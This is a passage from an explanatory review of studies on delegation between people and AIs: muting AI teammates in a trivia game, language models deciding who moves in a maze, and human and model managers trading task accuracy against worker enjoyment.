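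Half of the game involved delegation. A moderator read out clues that became steadily easier, and any person or AI could buzz in and answer immediately. A right answer earned ten points. A wrong answer before the end of the question lost five points and barred the whole team from answering that question again. Teams could mute an AI teammate before the game or between questions, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game.

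Leaving an AI unmuted is a form of delegation, because its answer counts before anyone on the team can check it. This is much coarser than handing over single photos, since the team decides only whether the AI may play, and the AI's program determines which questions it buzzes on. The game combines human-led and AI-led choices, so it can't show which works better.

The AIs were wrong on 29.4% of their buzzes, compared with 20.0% for people. Some of this gap may reflect timing, since a player who waits for easier clues makes fewer mistakes. Still, it shows that an AI doesn't always judge its own knowledge better than a person does.

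Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active throughout. Gor and colleagues estimate that these teams achieved 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how every question would go. In the 2018 photo experiment, human-led delegation achieved about 13% of the possible improvement over people alone. The two figures measure different things, but muting should be easier than delegating photos. The players were experts and saw every AI buzz succeed or fail, and an AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether they muted it. They only had to judge whether an AI was worth keeping active overall, whereas the photo workers had to predict their own mistakes one photo at a time.

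Compared with what perfect foresight would recommend, teams muted AIs too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. Muting late means delegating too much, whereas people delegated too little with photos. But a team that waits for evidence before muting an AI will always look late compared with someone who knows the future, so late muting isn't a sign of poor judgement. Gor and colleagues also report that teams muted 3.4 questions too early on average. This can't be right if the early cases were 9.8 questions early, as they say, because 18% of 9.8 is 1.8 and the late cases would reduce the average further.

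In the other half of the game, teams received advice from both AIs. They first gave their own answer, then saw each AI's answer with an explanation and a confidence score, and then gave a final answer.

| Answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Better of the two AIs on each question | 77.6% |
| At least one of the team and the two AIs | 81.2% |
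| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The study's main finding, that people and AIs together beat either alone, comes from this half, so it doesn't show a gain from delegation. The final score was slightly above the highest score possible from dividing the questions perfectly, because teams sometimes worked out an answer that nobody had given at first. Delegation can't produce such answers, because each final answer comes from one party working alone. The question writers also tried to write questions where people and AIs would make up for each other's weaknesses, so ordinary questions would probably offer less room for improvement.

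In about half of the cases, the expert teams had no answer of their own or weren't confident in the one they had, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. People can recognize their own ignorance more easily in trivia than when identifying dog breeds, because a trivia player who has never heard of something usually notices.

The AIs' confidence scores were little help when their answers conflicted. On one question, an AI gave the wrong chemical element with 93% confidence while the other gave the right one with 87%. Gor and colleagues conclude that choosing by confidence was barely better than chance, but their detailed breakdown implies that teams did this only about 11 times and were right six times. The scores could still plausibly mislead, because different people had built the agents and the scores weren't on a common scale. A confidence cut-off that works for one AI could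 therefore fail when an employer applies it to several.

### Language models choosing who moves

The AIs in the earlier experiments handed over items by a rule that researchers had written. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) let language models decide when to delegate. A model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze and won together if either figure reached the target within ten turns. On each turn, the model could move its own figure or give the move to the person, with or without suggesting a direction. The person could ignore the suggestion.

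The researchers varied which figure, if either, started closer to the target. Either one figure started five moves away and the other seven, or both started in the same square, five moves away. Each model was given the whole maze but had to work out the distances itself. The table shows how often each model gave the first move to the person.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Model closer | Equal distance | Person closer |
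|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models almost always made the first move themselves when the person had no advantage, and involved the person in about 80% of first moves when the person was closer. Command R, a much weaker model from 2024, showed no such pattern. An overall delegation rate would hide this difference. Across the three starting positions, GPT 5.6 Sol delegated an average of about 28% of first moves and Command R about 43%, which could make the weaker model look like the better collaborator.

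All four human players were authors of the paper. They couldn't have influenced the figures in the table, because the model chose who would move first before the person had done anything, but their behaviour could have affected how often the pair finished the maze. A bigger weakness is that the 40 first moves in each cell come from the same ten mazes, played once with each person. With only four models, the study also can't establish that greater ability causes better allocation.

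The task tests only part of what a good delegator needs. The person's advantage was visible on the map, so the models had to compare two distances but didn't have to predict which of their own answers would be wrong. Command R's results suggest that it lacked this second ability. A model that fails on most mazes should give nearly every move to the person, whoever is closer, but Command R kept more than half of the first moves. Pairs with Command R finished only 17.5% to 45% of mazes, depending on the starting position. Li and colleagues measured solo performance only for the models, so it isn't clear how much the person could have improved on this.

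No model delegated the first move to the person without suggesting a direction. Li and colleagues describe this as keeping a role in the decision. Suggesting a direction was also sensible, because the person saw only the part of the maze around their own figure and would otherwise have had to guess.

In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 manage 20 simulated projects with human and AI workers. GPT-5 struggled to meet the goals, respect the constraints and finish quickly all at once.

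### When the allocator also cares about enjoyment

Only one of the recent studies gave people and AIs the same allocation decisions. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people and 21 language models to play a manager who assigns projects to a human or an AI worker. For each project, the manager saw the difference in the two workers' expected accuracy, and how much more or less the human would enjoy the project than their usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100.

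The manager was neither of the workers, so this isn't delegation in either direction. The study is still useful because managers didn't have to judge their own ability or guess the AI's. A manager who cared only about accuracy could pick the more accurate worker every time.

People often didn't. Collins and colleagues fitted this model to the choices of the first 200 people:

log-odds of choosing the human = constant + *a* × accuracy difference + *b* × enjoyment

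The ratio *a*/*b*, the number of enjoyment points that offset one point of accuracy, was 3.46. Leaving aside any general preference for one kind of worker, the typical manager would be about equally likely to choose either if the AI was ten points more accurate and the human would enjoy the project about 35 points more than their usual work. Managers gave more weight to sparing the human unpleasant work than to providing pleasant work. The ratio was 3.01 for unpleasant work and 4.05 for pleasant work.

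In a second experiment with 600 people, the projects had low, medium or high stakes. The ratio rose from 2.96 at low stakes to 4.03 at medium and 6.11 at high, so people gave up less accuracy as the stakes increased, but they still gave up some.

Most of the language models also traded accuracy for enjoyment, at widely varying rates. They reacted to the stakes much more strongly than people did. When stakes were low, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, and when stakes were high, 19 gave it less. Five models never chose the less accurate worker for the sake of enjoyment in high-stakes projects. An employer who lets a language model assign work therefore can't assume that it will maximise accuracy or make the same compromises as a human manager.

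These results complicate the idea of under-delegation, which counts it as a loss whenever a person keeps an item that the AI would have done better. People may knowingly accept that loss to make their work more enjoyable. This probably explains little of the behavior in the photo experiments, where workers earned money for each correct answer and had little reason to enjoy the task. It could matter more in jobs that people like.

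The exact exchange rates are less reliable than the general pattern. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody did the work or suffered from a bad result. Apart from the stakes, the managers saw only two numbers for each project, which may have encouraged them to use both. The size of an enjoyment point is also arbitrary, so a different scale would have produced a different ratio.
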